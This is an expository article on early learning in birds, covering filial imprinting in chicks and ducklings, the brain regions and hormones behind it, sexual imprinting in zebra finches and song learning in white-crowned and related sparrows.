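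In the final test, the chicks that had rested first had an average preference score of 84.8. Those that had rested second scored 56.2, which was not significantly different from no preference. The number of neurons responding to the red box had roughly doubled in the first group but fallen back to about its starting level in the second.

Both groups had the same opportunity to rest, so the difference came from when they rested. Tiredness during the test does not explain it, because the experimenters had just been disturbing the group that did better. Early disturbance may still have harmed the memory through stress as well as lost sleep.

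Nicol and McCabe later found that passing a weak alternating current through the skull could protect the memory when sleep was disturbed. Their chicks averaged 73.0 after training. After six hours of disturbed sleep, unstimulated chicks averaged 64.1 and stimulated chicks averaged 73.2. Stimulation at 0.75 cycles per second worked about as well as stimulation at 6. Disturbing sleep did less damage here than in the 2008 experiment, so it may weaken the memory without always erasing it.

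### Left, right and a second store

The left and right sides of the IMM have different functions. Horn, McCabe and their colleagues showed this by removing one side shortly after training and the other about a day later. After both operations, chicks had lost their preference if the right side was removed first, because the memory then depended on the left side, but they kept it if the left side was removed first.

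The researchers concluded that the left IMM stores the memory, while the right IMM helps to establish a second store in an unknown location, which they called S′. S′ seems to allow more flexible use of the memory. Chicks that had S′ but no IMM still grouped together objects they had seen in rapid alternation, whereas chicks with only the left IMM did not.

In *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks*, Behroozi, Lorenzi and colleagues (2024) looked for S′ with a brain scanner. Functional MRI detects changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity. Each chick first spent two days with a ball that flickered either red or blue. The researchers then wrapped the chick in tissue paper, steadied its head with modelling clay and showed it both colours in the scanner. They obtained usable scans from nine chicks trained on red and eight trained on blue.

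When they combined the two groups, they found no brain region that responded more to the familiar colour than to the other. A behavioural test may explain this. Another 24 chicks preferred red overall, and the colour they were trained on made no significant difference. The researchers therefore analysed the two groups separately. In the chicks trained on red, red light produced more activity than blue in a network that included the hippocampus, the medial striatum and an area that they compare to the mammalian prefrontal cortex. They propose that this whole network may be S′.

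This is weak evidence for a memory, because chicks tend to like red anyway. A better test compares the response to red in chicks trained on red with the response in chicks trained on blue. The researchers found no significant difference, but with so few chicks they could easily have missed one. The scans suggest places to look for S′ but do not establish where it is.

Behroozi and colleagues also describe the store in the left IMM as temporary, while McCabe and Bolhuis treat it as long-term. The lesion experiments show that this store can hold the memory for at least a day, but they don't show how much longer.

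### Why researchers infer two processes

In 1984, Horn and McCabe compared the effects of IMM lesions across several experiments. The lesions removed learned preferences for artificial objects such as the red box, but only partly removed the preference for a stuffed jungle fowl. Johnson and Horn then found that chicks without an IMM still develop the predisposition towards hens in general, but cannot learn to recognise one stuffed fowl and prefer it to another.

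Drugs and hormones can also affect imprinting and the predisposition differently. DSP4, a toxin that depletes the signalling chemical noradrenaline, impairs imprinting at a dose that does not abolish the predisposition, although McCabe notes that it delays the period in which handling can bring the predisposition out. When Bolhuis, McCabe and Horn injected chicks with testosterone shortly after hatching, it strengthened the preferences of those trained on a stuffed fowl but not of those trained on the red box.

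The two influences also seem to add together in normal chicks. Johnson, Bolhuis and Horn exposed chicks to a stuffed fowl, a red box or plain white light, then let them choose between the fowl and the box either two hours or a day later. All three groups, including the chicks trained on the box, preferred the fowl more strongly after a day than after two hours. But the effect of training stayed about the same size. Both results are what one would expect if a growing attraction to the fowl added to a separate, stable effect of learning.

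The inference from the lesions assumes that the predisposition survived because it does not need the IMM. Alternatively, a single system could handle both the predisposition and learning, and could still respond to a particularly effective object when damaged. But a stuffed fowl is not easier to learn than an artificial object, and in some experiments chicks needed more time with the fowl to reach a similar score.

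The inference also holds only if the lesions did not impair vision, motivation or learning in general. Lesioned chicks could still learn which of two patterns brought warm air, and they could learn a task rewarded with a view of the imprinting object. Evidently they could see the object and still found it rewarding, even though exposure to it did not lead them to prefer it to others.

The evidence from DSP4 is less specific because noradrenaline acts in many parts of the brain. It suggests that the two processes differ chemically, but it doesn't show where either takes place. A treatment that removed the predisposition and left imprinting intact would strengthen the case that the two processes are separate.

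Even if the processes are separate, they may influence each other. In one study, chicks that lacked the preference for a stuffed fowl had more Fos in the IMM than chicks that had it. The predisposition may therefore affect activity in the IMM even though it does not depend on that region.

### How a memory could come to control approach

The genes cannot specify which neurons will represent a red box, but those neurons must come to make the chick approach it. In 1994, Bateson and Horn used a computer model to show how this could happen. The model has three layers. Units in the first layer respond to features such as colour and shape. Units in the second have no fixed meaning at the start, and their activity fluctuates at random. The third layer controls approach.

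When the model is shown a red box, one unit in the second layer happens to be more active than the rest and suppresses them. Connections strengthen when the units at both ends are active, so the winning unit becomes more strongly connected to both the features of the box and the approach system. From then on, it represents the box and triggers approach. This unit did not have to be chosen in advance, because every unit in the second layer already had a modifiable connection to the approach system.

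The model also has direct connections from the first layer to the third, so it can have predispositions that do not depend on the second layer. It can therefore reproduce the effect of IMM lesions, though largely because Bateson and Horn designed it with two routes. It does not produce the temporary preference for slight novelty. McCabe says that researchers have yet to fully check models of this kind against the biology, so this one shows one way a drive could become attached to a learned object but does not establish that a chick's brain works that way.

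### Can a duckling imprint on a relation?

A young bird might recognise its imprinting object by storing something like a picture of it. In 2016, Antone Martinho and Alex Kacelnik reported that ducklings can also learn an abstract relation, such as whether two objects match. They exposed newly hatched mallards to a moving pair of objects that had either the same shape or different shapes. Each duckling could then choose between two new pairs, one matching and one not. All the shapes were new, so the duckling could not choose by looking for a familiar one. Other ducklings had a similar test with colours.

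According to Lifelines Blog's *Study suggests ducklings understand same vs different* (2016), 32 of 47 ducklings in the shape experiment followed the pair with the familiar relation, as did 45 of 66 in the colour experiment. If each duckling had chosen at random, results at least this uneven would occur about 2 per cent of the time for shape and less than 1 per cent for colour.

These calculations depend on each duckling having had a clear preference, and critics questioned how Martinho and Kacelnik had identified the preferred pair. A simple count can give a duckling with a slight preference the same weight as one that follows a single pair throughout. Hupé (2017), in *Comment on "Ducklings imprint on the relational concept of 'same or different'"*, argued that a more robust analysis of the data put the conclusion in doubt. Langbein and Puppe also criticised the statistics. Martinho and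 Kacelnik replied, in *Response to Comments on "Ducklings imprint on the relational concept of 'same or different'"*, that their analysis was still the most appropriate for their data and design. A new experiment with more ducklings would do more to settle this than another analysis of the same birds.

Even if the result holds, the ducklings may not have a concept of "same". A matching pair contains less variety than a mismatched one, so a duckling could choose correctly by preferring the amount of variety it had seen before. As its title indicates, *Ducklings imprint on chromatic heterogeneity* (2019) concerns variety in an object's colours. Learning about variety would still go beyond storing a picture, but it would require less abstraction than recognising that two objects match.

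Attempts to extend the finding to sound have been inconclusive. *Imprinting on time-structured acoustic stimuli in ducklings* (2021) tested whether ducklings would learn the length of the silent gap between two sounds and prefer the same gap between new sounds. The ducklings showed only a weak tendency to do so. When one option was duck calls, they consistently approached it, even if the gap was not the one they had heard before.

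## When a chick can imprint, and when it can change its mind

Chicks and ducklings imprint most readily in their first few days, but experiments have produced different estimates of when they stop being able to. In 1959 Eckhard Hess reported that ducklings became more likely to respond to a conspicuous object until about 15 hours after hatching, and that by 30 hours almost none responded. Bolhuis contrasts this much-cited result with a 1970 experiment by Smith and Nott, who used an object that chicks could both see and hear. Their chicks started following it as late as ten days after hatching. So the apparent length of the sensitive period depends partly on the object used.

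McCabe points out that a bird cannot imprint until it can see an object, is motivated to approach it and can walk towards it. Experience can also help, since chicks imprint faster after a brief exposure to white light. The end of the period is harder to explain, because a four-day-old chick sees and walks well but in many experiments no longer imprints.

### Thyroid hormone

In 2012, Shinji Yamaguchi and colleagues found that a thyroid hormone, T3, affects when chicks can imprint. They trained one-day-old chicks for an hour and looked for genes that had become more active in the brain. One of the 18 they found was the gene for Dio2, an enzyme in the walls of the brain's blood vessels. Dio2 converts thyroxine, the form of the hormone that arrives in the blood, into T3, the active form.

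Trained chicks had 1.7 times as much T3 in their brains as chicks that had stayed in the dark or had seen only the training light going on and off. Their blood T3 levels were no different, which suggests that the extra T3 came from conversion in the brain. When the researchers cut the training short so that some chicks learned well and others badly, the good learners had more T3.

The researchers then gave chicks a drug that inhibits Dio2. It impaired imprinting whether they injected it into a vein or directly into the IMM, where the memory forms. T3 still helped chicks that had received the drug, but thyroxine helped them much less, as one would expect if the drug prevented the conversion of thyroxine to T3. If the drug had impaired imprinting only by making the chicks ill, it should have interfered with both hormones.

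Finally, the researchers gave T3 to chicks that were too old to imprint. Dark-reared chicks could imprint for the first three days but not on day 4. An injection of T3 half an hour before training restored the ability on days 4 and 6. Caffeine, testosterone, dopamine, serotonin and noradrenaline did not restore it on day 4, so T3 probably did more than make the chicks more alert. By day 8, an injection shortly before training no longer worked.

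T3 also had a longer-lasting effect. Chicks that received it on day 1, without any training, could still imprint on day 8. Similarly, chicks that had imprinted on one object on day 1 could learn a second on day 4, even if the researchers blocked the hormone just before the second session. Yamaguchi and his colleagues call this "memory priming". But McCabe notes that extra thyroid hormone cannot extend the sensitive period beyond about ten days after hatching, so something else must also limit it.

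Yamaguchi and his colleagues concluded that T3 determines when the sensitive period starts, but the experiments show more clearly that chicks need T3 to imprint. The level of this hormone in the brain starts to rise days before hatching, peaks around hatching and falls to a low level by day 5, though training also raises it. An older chick may therefore fail to imprint because it has too little T3.

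The hormone also affects other kinds of learning. Chicks that had received T3 or imprinted on day 1 did better on day 4 at learning which colour to peck for a reward. *Perihatch surge of thyroid hormone drives cognitive flexibility in newborn chicks* (2024) reports that imprinted chicks adapted better than unimprinted ones when the rules of a task changed, and that T3 gave unimprinted chicks a similar advantage.

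### The hormone and biological motion

Chicks can develop a preference for biological motion after watching other kinds of movement, but this too becomes harder after a few days. In *Thyroid Hormone Sensitizes the Imprinting-Associated Induction of Biological Motion Preference*, Miura, Aoki and colleagues (2018) tested whether developing this preference also depends on T3. They trained chicks on a video of a rotating red toy, which did not move like an animal. Each chick then chose between a walking chick shown as dots of light and the same dots sliding in a straight line, and between the red toy and a yellow one.

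On day 1, chicks given the Dio2 inhibitor had a weaker preference for the walking chick than untreated chicks did (p = 0.023), and a much weaker preference for the red toy. On day 4, T3 clearly improved imprinting, but its effect on the preference for biological motion was not statistically significant (p = 0.080). The day 4 comparison included only 22 chicks, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

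The researchers concluded that T3 is necessary for the preference and at least partly sufficient to produce it, though the evidence for sufficiency is the non-significant result. The inhibitor also stopped the chicks from imprinting, which complicates the claim that T3 is necessary. Blocking T3 may have weakened the preference directly, or by preventing imprinting, which may help bring out the preference. Every chick with a strong preference for biological motion had also imprinted strongly, but some chicks imprinted strongly without showing the preference. This pattern would fit a sequence that Miura and colleagues consider possible, in which T3 acts on imprinting first and imprinting then affects the preference.

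### Two receptors for the same signal

GABA is the main chemical that neurons use to inhibit one another, and it acts through two kinds of receptor. GABA-A receptors quickly make a neuron less likely to fire. GABA-B receptors act more slowly, and one of their effects is to reduce the release of GABA itself, so they can weaken the inhibition that GABA-A receptors produce.

Aoki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2018), in *GABA-A and GABA-B Receptors in Filial Imprinting Linked With Opening and Closing*, found that the balance between the two changes as the sensitive period ends. In the forebrains of dark-reared chicks, the gene for a GABA-B receptor was more active than the gene for a GABA-A receptor on day 1, and less active on day 5. The researchers then injected drugs into the IMM shortly before training to activate or block each receptor:

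| Drug | Imprinting on day 1 | Imprinting on day 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activates GABA-B | No significant change | Improved |
| Blocks GABA-B | Impaired | No significant change |
| Activates GABA-A | Impaired | No significant change |
| Blocks GABA-A | No significant change | Improved |

So activity at GABA-B receptors supports imprinting, and activity at GABA-A receptors works against it. The results that show no significant change are less informative than they seem, because untreated chicks already imprint well on day 1 and hardly at all on day 4. This leaves little room for a drug to improve imprinting on day 1 or impair it on day 4.

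On day 4, drugs that either activated GABA-A receptors or blocked GABA-B receptors reduced the benefit of a T3 injection, which suggests that T3 works at least partly through these receptors. But the receptors cannot account for everything T3 does, because a drug that activated GABA-B receptors or blocked GABA-A receptors on day 1 did not help chicks to imprint on day 4, whereas T3 did.

Aoki and colleagues propose that the balance of receptors determines when the period opens and closes. But they measured the change in balance across the whole forebrain, and examined receptors in the IMM only on the day of hatching. Their control chicks had a needle inserted into the IMM but received no fluid, so the comparison does not fully control for the injection. Different drugs had opposite effects, though, so the injection alone is unlikely to explain the results. It would help to know whether the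 balance changes in the IMM, and whether preventing that change keeps the period open.

### What ends the sensitive period

Changes in hormones and receptors suggest that the brain becomes less able to imprint with age, whatever the chick has experienced. Another explanation is that learning itself ends the imprinting period. Once a chick becomes attached to one object, it avoids unfamiliar ones, so it never stays near a new object long enough to imprint on it. *Resurgence of an Inborn Attraction for Animate Objects via Thyroid Hormone T3* describes imprinting as a "self-terminating process" of this kind, and says that the period can last a few days longer when no suitable object is available.

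Rearing a young bird with nothing to become attached to can test whether an internal clock or learning ends the critical period. If a clock ends it, the period should end on time anyway. In 1961, Moltz and Stettner reared ducklings in diffuse light without visible patterns, and the birds remained responsive to a conspicuous object for longer than usual. This supports the idea that learning ends the period.

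Another way is to keep an older bird close to an object it would otherwise avoid. If avoidance is all that prevents imprinting, the bird should still be able to imprint on the object. Hoffman and his colleagues found that forced exposure could overcome birds' fear of a new object, after which they became attached to it. Bolhuis argues that this refutes the idea of a strict sensitive period.

The 2012 hormone experiments suggest the opposite. Dark-reared chicks had seen even less than Moltz and Stettner's ducklings, but they could no longer imprint on day 4. Chicks that had imprinted on day 1 should have been especially wary of a new object, yet they learned one on day 4. Early learning seems to have kept the period open here.

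Fear of new things may also grow without any attachment. Spalding's three hooded chicks fled from him at nearly four days old, although they had seen nothing they could have imprinted on. *Peer attachment formation by systemic redox regulation with social training after a sensitive period* reports that chicks that lived alone until day 6 became attached to companions when they joined a group, but about half of those that lived alone until day 7 later froze or tried to escape.

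A chick living alone in the light may still have something to imprint on. Bateson found that chicks learn about their surroundings and later approach things that resemble those surroundings. A solitary chick might avoid other chicks because it is attached to the walls of its cage.

The evidence fits a combination of the two accounts better than either alone. Chicks reared in darkness seem to become less able to imprint with age, and chicks that have imprinted avoid new things. Enough exposure to an attractive object can sometimes overcome both effects. The dark-reared chicks in the hormone experiments had a relatively short training session on day 4. Keeping dark-reared chicks of that age beside an object for several days would show whether they had lost the ability to imprint or just needed more time.

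Gabriel Horn suggested that an older chick can still form a memory of an object as well as ever, but that the memory becomes linked less easily to the system that controls approach. On this view, the sensitive period applies mainly to forming that link. This would explain how an older chick could recognise an object without wanting to be near it.

### Replacing one attachment with another

Salzen and Meyer's experiments are among those that refuted the strong form of Lorenz's claim, that a bird never transfers its attachment. They kept chicks for three days with a coloured ball hanging in the cage, and the chicks came to prefer it to a ball of another colour. They then replaced the first ball with the second, and after three more days the chicks preferred the second.

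Some evidence supports a weaker version of the claim, that a bird can change its preference but does not forget its first object. When Cherfas and Scott repeated the experiment and then isolated the chicks for three days, the reversal did not last. Bolhuis and Bateson gave chicks three days with one object, three with another, and then three with both. The chicks went back to preferring the first object if the two differed in colour, shape and pattern, but ended up with no significant preference if they differed only in colour.

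Bateson explained this by distinguishing a large system for recognising objects from a much smaller one that controls behaviour. As a chick learns about an object, its memory of that object takes over part of the control system, and no other object's memory can then take over that part. Unused connections weaken but can recover, so a chick that has switched to a second object still remembers the first, and that memory may regain control.

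How long the first exposure lasts also matters. In *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting*, Lemaire and colleagues (2021) exposed chicks to a blue or green object for either 14 hours over one day or 42 hours over three days, then tracked their preferences automatically for six days. Three days of exposure produced a strong and stable preference for either colour. After a single day, chicks trained on blue continued to prefer it, but by the fourth day of testing those trained on green no longer significantly preferred it and spent more time exploring the blue object. Blue is generally a more effective imprinting colour than green, so a preference that training had not produced seems to have replaced a weak first attachment. A single test soon after training would not have detected this change.

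### A hen after a box, and a box after a hen

Chicks switch to a new object less readily from a live hen than from an artificial object. Boakes and Panter gave some chicks a live hen for their first two days and others a moving toy windmill. All of them then spent three days with a moving cup. The chicks that had started with the windmill became attached to the cup, but those that had started with the hen did not. This result does not show that the hen's appearance made the difference, because a live hen is also warm, calls to the chicks and responds to them.

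In 1988, Bolhuis and Trooster compared a rotating stuffed jungle fowl with a rotating red box that was about equally attractive to chicks. They trained day-old chicks on one object and the next day on the other, testing their preference after each session. Exposure to the fowl significantly changed the preference of chicks first trained on the box, but exposure to the box did not significantly change the preference of chicks first trained on the fowl. This was true even when the box-trained chicks had shown the stronger preference in the first test, so weaker initial learning does not explain why their preference changed.

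Bolhuis and Trooster explained the asymmetry by adding the effect of the predisposition to the effect of learning. An example with invented numbers shows how the same amount of learning about each object could produce an asymmetry. Suppose that a day of training adds 3 units of attraction to either object, and that the predisposition adds 2 units to the fowl but develops only on the second day. At the first test, each group prefers the object it has seen by 3 to 0. By the second test, both groups have trained on both objects and prefer the fowl by 5 to 3, so the chicks that started with the box have changed their preference, while those that started with the fowl have kept theirs.

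If this explanation is right, chicks should be able to switch from one hen to another, because the predisposition favours both. Kent tested this with live hens. Chicks preferred a hen to a stranger after living with her for three days, but switched their preference to a second hen after three days with that one. They also lost their preference for a familiar hen after only four hours away from her. These results are strong evidence against irreversible attachment to a live hen, and they suggest that Boakes and Panter's chicks were keeping to hens in general as well as to one particular hen.

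Chicks trained on a box also shift their preference towards the fowl without further training, as the predisposition develops. The predisposition does not stop them from learning about other things. Bolhuis, Johnson and Horn let chicks develop a preference for the fowl before training them on the red box, and the chicks still learned about the box.

The brain also appears to respond differently to the two objects. In *The power of innate*, Cherepov, Tiunova and Anokhin (2022) found that chicks approached a stuffed fowl more than a red box during training. Yet chicks trained on the box had more activity of the gene for Fos, the marker of neural activity, in the IMM and several other regions. This may be because chicks have more to learn about an object they are not already inclined to approach, but the amount of gene activity alone is not enough to establish that.

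These results suggest how a predisposition could correct a bad first choice. A chick that became attached to a bright object near the nest would still be increasingly drawn to anything with a hen's head and neck. If a hen were nearby, the chick would spend more time with her and learn what she looked like, and this new attachment would be more stable than the old one. A chick that first became attached to a hen would be unlikely to switch to an object. But the predisposition draws a chick to any hen, so it could not correct an attachment to the wrong one.

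### Sexual imprinting and first courtship

Early experience also affects which animals a bird will later court, and this preference can change again in adulthood. Researchers have studied this most closely in zebra finches, small songbirds that depend on their parents for several weeks. When researchers place zebra finch eggs in the nests of Bengalese finches, a related species, males raised by the foster parents usually prefer to court Bengalese finch females.

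Immelmann, Pröve and colleagues (1991), in *Influence of adult courtship experience on the development of sexual preferences*, tested how permanent this preference is. They isolated foster-reared males until they were 100 days old, then gave about half of them two short tests, totaling 40 minutes, with females of both species. The males then lived with a zebra finch female for seven months. More than half of the males that had taken the tests still preferred Bengalese finches. Males without that experience were more likely to change their preference. Immelmann and colleagues got the same results when they retested the birds 7 to 12 months later.

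Immelmann and his colleagues proposed that sexual imprinting has two stages. A young bird first learns what its parents look like, and its first courtship then either consolidates that preference or allows a new one to replace it. But their males had seen both zebra finches and Bengalese finches in the tests, then spent much longer with zebra finches. In *Stabilization of Sexual Preferences by Sexual Experience in Male Zebra Finches*, Bischof and Clayton (1991) therefore gave each male a week with a female of each species and varied only the order. They measured each male's preference by the share of his song he directed at a zebra finch female when he could also sing to a Bengalese finch.

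| Raised by | First adult female | Second adult female | Average share of song to zebra finch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra finches | Zebra finch | Bengalese finch | 100% |
| Zebra finches | Bengalese finch | Zebra finch | 96% |
| Bengalese finches | Bengalese finch | Zebra finch | 15% |
| Bengalese finches | Zebra finch | Bengalese finch | 48% |

For foster-reared males, the first female mattered more than the second. Although the last group averaged 48 per cent, only two of its males had no clear preference between the species. Four preferred zebra finches and four preferred Bengalese finches. Another group with the same experience also varied widely.

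Some of this variation reflected how the males had behaved. The more a male sang to the zebra finch during the first week, the more he later preferred zebra finches, but his behaviour in the second week did not predict his preference. In each of the four clutches with more than one male, the brother that had earlier begged more from his foster parents, and received more food from them, later had a stronger preference for Bengalese finches.

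Males that had grown up with zebra finches kept their preference whichever female they met first. Bischof and Clayton see this as a bias towards the bird's own species. It might also come from early experience, because the foster-reared males grew up with both Bengalese finch parents and zebra finch siblings, while the other males had seen only zebra finches in the nest. The researchers found no link between how much the males interacted with their siblings and what they later preferred, but that does not rule out an effect of simply growing up with them.

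First courtship thus works like a second sensitive period, although a mate may not be necessary. Oetting, Proeve and Bischof (1995), in *Sexual imprinting as a two-stage process*, gave foster-reared males a nestbox for 24 hours at 99 days old. The males later developed an exclusive preference for Bengalese finches. The arousal that comes with an opportunity to breed may therefore be enough to consolidate a preference, without the bird checking its memory against a real female. Isolation probably also exaggerates the importance of the first encounter, since males in a normal flock would have many while growing up.

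Female zebra finches seem to take longer than males to settle on a preference. In *Sexual Imprinting in Female Zebra Finches*, Oetting and Bischof found that foster-reared females that had met only a Bengalese finch male preferred Bengalese finches, and a week with a zebra finch male more than five months later did not change this. But females that spent an hour with a male of each species, four days apart, had no clear preference on average, whichever male they met first, so the second meeting still affected their preference.

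After four months without seeing a male, the females whose first meeting was with the zebra finch shifted significantly back towards the species that had raised them. After another week with a zebra finch male, most shifted towards zebra finches again. As with the chicks that returned to their first imprinting object, new experience seems to have changed which memory guided their choices without erasing the older one.

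## How young sparrows select which song to learn

Early experience affects what a songbird sings as well as which species it courts. The song of the North American white-crowned sparrow opens with a whistle that hardly varies between males. According to Graham Davey, the more complex trill that follows belongs to a local dialect, which each bird has to learn. A young male can usually hear other species singing nearby, but he normally copies only the song of his own species.

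A young male sparrow first memorises songs he hears, and later practises until his own song matches what he remembers. In laboratory studies of Nuttall's white-crowned sparrows, birds start singing a quiet, rambling "subsong" at about 36 days old but do not settle on a final song until a median age of 323 days (*Acoustic adaptation to city noise through vocal learning by a songbird*). Experimenters can therefore control what a bird hears in its first weeks, then wait most of a year to find out what it learned.

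### What isolated and tape-tutored birds sing

The idea that songbirds learn only at certain ages is old. Baron von Pernau described a limited learning period in chaffinches in work published in 1768 (*Social interaction and vocal development in birds*). Peter Marler tested the idea in white-crowned sparrows by taking young birds from the wild, rearing them by hand out of earshot of other birds, and playing them recorded songs at chosen ages. His 1970 paper became the model for later work. The method compares four kinds of upbringing:

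| What the young bird hears | What the comparison tests | What white-crowned sparrows later sing |
|---|---|---|
| No adult song | What develops without a model | A simple, abnormal song |
| Its own species | Whether hearing song is enough | A good copy |
| Only another species | Whether any song will do | A song much like an isolated bird's |
| Both species | Which one the bird selects | A copy of its own species |

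The third row shows that Marler's birds generally did not copy the other species' song even when they had nothing else to learn from. This matters because a bird that copies its own species when it hears both songs might just find that song easier or more interesting.

Tapes also had to be played at the right age, usually given in textbooks and repeated in a SparkNotes study guide as 10 to 50 days after hatching. White-crowned sparrows leave the nest around day 10 and do not later sing songs they heard only as nestlings.

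In 1977, Marler and Susan Peters studied how young swamp sparrows select a song to learn. A swamp sparrow repeats one syllable at a steady tempo, while the related song sparrow sings several different segments. Marler and Peters rearranged syllables from recordings of both species so that each species' syllables appeared in both kinds of pattern. The young swamp sparrows selected mainly by the sound of the syllables, copying those of their own species from either pattern and ignoring those of the song sparrow.

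All these experiments measure learning by what the adult bird sings. Fujii, Coulter and colleagues (2022), in *Song Preference in Female and Juvenile Songbirds*, point out that this measure cannot distinguish a preference for certain sounds from an inability to produce others. For example, a bird might memorise a foreign song but never sing it.

### Why a bird has to hear itself

Masakazu Konishi tested how a memorised song comes to control the voice in *The role of auditory feedback in the control of vocalization* (1965). He let young white-crowned sparrows hear a wild bird's song during the learning period, then deafened some of them before they began to sing. The birds that could still hear copied the song fairly well. The deafened birds could not reproduce it, and their song was as abnormal as that of deaf birds that had never learned one.

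The deaf birds' failure to sing the song they had memorised suggests that the memory is a record of how the song should sound, which a bird can use only by comparing its own voice with it. If the memory were a set of instructions for the muscles, the deaf birds should have been able to follow it. Birds that Konishi deafened after they had sung kept their songs fairly well, so a bird depends much less on this comparison once it has practised.

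The deaf birds still progressed gradually towards a final song, as hearing birds do, and differences between individuals persisted, but the fine details of their songs never became stable.

Konishi also gave testosterone to females, which do not naturally sing in this species. They then sang the dialects they had heard when young. They had evidently memorised songs they would otherwise never have sung, so a bird that does not sing may still have learned songs.

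### A whistle that lets other sounds in

Jill Soha and Marler tested whether white-crowned sparrows reject foreign songs because of how they listen or because of what they can sing. Every normal white-crowned sparrow song starts with a whistle. In *A species-specific acoustic cue for selective song learning in the white-crowned sparrow* (2000), they tutored birds of the mountain subspecies with altered recordings in which this whistle introduced material from other species. Some of it came from the hermit thrush, whose notes sound quite unlike anything in a white-crowned sparrow's song.

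With the whistle as a cue, the birds learned sounds they normally reject, including the thrush notes. A taped whistle could not have given them the vocal ability to sing these notes, so they must already have had it. Soha and Marler concluded that selectivity comes mainly from how young birds process what they hear. The birds may be unable to produce some other sounds, but that does not explain why they usually ignore thrush notes.

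A chick's crude response to a head and neck usually leads it to a hen, but the chick must still learn what she looks like. Similarly, the whistle helps a young sparrow recognize a song that is probably worth learning, without innately specifying the rest. A more complete specification would be a disadvantage, because the trill differs between dialects and a male needs to learn the local one. A young bird can learn the wrong thing if the cue accompanies the wrong song or object, but this rarely happens outside a laboratory.

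Chicks will imprint on a red box that has no head, so a head helps but is not required. For a sparrow learning from tapes, the whistle seems closer to a requirement.

Other species may use similar cues. Cowbirds lay their eggs in other species' nests, so a young cowbird has to learn its own species' song despite growing up without adults of its kind. Louder, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2019) report in *An Acoustic Password Enhances Auditory Learning in Juvenile Brood Parasitic Cowbirds* that a "password" sound improves this learning.

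The whistle may not be the only cue for white-crowned sparrows. Whaling, Solis and colleagues (1997), in *Acoustic and neural bases for innate recognition of song*, played songs to fledglings with no experience of song and measured how much they called in reply. The birds responded as strongly to songs built from a single white-crowned sparrow phrase, and to songs played backwards, as to normal song. They did not need the whole song or its usual order. But a steady whistle sounds much the same in reverse, so the backwards songs may still have contained that cue.

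### Live tutors and the age limit

Luis Baptista and Lewis Petrinovich suspected that the limits in Marler's experiments came from teaching the birds with tapes. In 1984 they reported that white-crowned sparrows could learn from a live adult in a neighbouring cage after day 50, when tapes were thought to no longer work. Some of their birds learned the song of a strawberry finch, an unrelated Asian species, although they could hear white-crowned sparrows singing in the same room. These results challenged both the age limit and the rule that sparrows copy only their own species.

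A loudspeaker playing taped song cannot approach a young bird or respond to it. *The Role of Social Interaction in Bird Song Learning* describes how reliance on tapes delayed the recognition that such social factors might be critical. Song also develops much faster in wild birds. In *Song Development and Territory Establishment in Nuttall's White-crowned Sparrows*, DeWolfe, Baptista and Petrinovich (1989) heard the first finished songs in late September from birds hatched that year, while laboratory birds of the same subspecies take most of a year to finish theirs. Contact with territorial adults may explain some of this difference, though laboratory birds differ from wild ones in many other ways.

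Douglas Nelson (1998) objected in *External Validity and Experimental Design* that Baptista and Petrinovich's experiments gave birds live tutors and tapes for different lengths of time. If birds with live tutors learned more, the longer exposure might have been the reason. To separate the effect of a live tutor from the effect of longer exposure, an experimenter would have to present live and recorded tutors at the same ages and for the same length of time.

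Nelson also argues that the experiments mixed two kinds of learning that happen at different ages. *Social interaction and sensitive phases for song learning* defines these as instructive learning, in which a bird memorises something new, and selective learning, in which experience determines which parts of its existing repertoire it keeps. Young white-crowned sparrows can learn several songs, but an adult male typically keeps the one most like his neighbours' (*Song and genetic divergence within a subspecies of white-crowned sparrow*). A male might memorise songs A and B in his first two months, then spend the winter beside an adult that sings B. If he then drops A, he will appear to have learned B from his neighbour months after the learning period ended.

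This explanation works less well for the strawberry finch. A young sparrow would not already have had that song in its repertoire, so it must have memorised it. But it could have done so without an unusually long learning period. In the laboratory studies, Nuttall's sparrows acquired songs between 20 and 130 days of age, with a median of 52, so a tutor that arrives on day 50 is in time for about half of normal learning.

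The evidence is against a sharp limit at 50 days, but it doesn't show that white-crowned sparrows can memorise new songs at any age. Nelson concludes that the sensitive period is the same for live and recorded tutors and falls within the first few months of life.

His criticism does much less to explain why the birds copied another species. A live tutor may hold a young bird's attention strongly enough to make up for the missing whistle. Fujii and colleagues describe some evidence for this in zebra finches. The finches pay closer attention to a live singer than to a loudspeaker, and the more attentive birds later copy more accurately.

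Birds do not always need a live singer to learn a song, even in the wild. Dan Mennill's team used loudspeakers to play songs from western savannah sparrows to a population on Kent Island, off the east coast of North America. Thirty males learned the new songs, and four of them passed the songs on to younger birds, according to Audubon's *An Experiment to Teach Sparrows New Songs Proved a Wild Success*. The thirty males copied the broadcast songs despite having plenty of contact with living adults.

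### Do nestlings already recognise their own species?

More recent experiments test birds before they have learned to sing. Researchers play songs to a nestling and count its chirps to measure its preference. The golden-crowned sparrow, the closest relative of the white-crowned sparrow, is a useful subject because the two species nest side by side in Alaska. Hudson and Shizuka (2017), in *Introductory whistle is sufficient for early song recognition by golden-crowned sparrow nestlings*, found that golden-crowned nestlings chirped more at their own species' opening whistle than at the white-crowned sparrow's. The nestlings chirped about as much at the whistle alone as at the full song.

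Nestlings can hear, so they might have learned this preference in the nest. To look for signs of such learning, Hudson, Creanza and Shizuka placed recorders beside 23 golden-crowned sparrow nests at dawn and counted the golden-crowned and white-crowned songs (*The Role of Nestling Acoustic Experience in Song Discrimination in a Sparrow*, 2020). They then played two minutes of one species' song to each of the 82 nestlings at 8 to 10 days old. The median response was 32 chirps to golden-crowned song and one to white-crowned song. Nestlings that had heard more white-crowned song in the nest did not respond to it significantly more.

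This is weaker evidence for an innate preference than it may seem. White-crowned sparrows contributed at most 19 per cent of the songs at any nest, so every nestling had mostly heard its own species and could have learned to prefer it. The estimates are also so imprecise that the response to white-crowned song, relative to golden-crowned song, could have doubled or fallen by more than half from the nests least exposed to white-crowned song to those most exposed.

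An earlier result from the same population makes learning in the nest more plausible. Golden-crowned nestlings responded as little to unfamiliar dialects of their own species as to white-crowned song. Familiarity with the local dialect would explain this more simply than an innate preference for it would.

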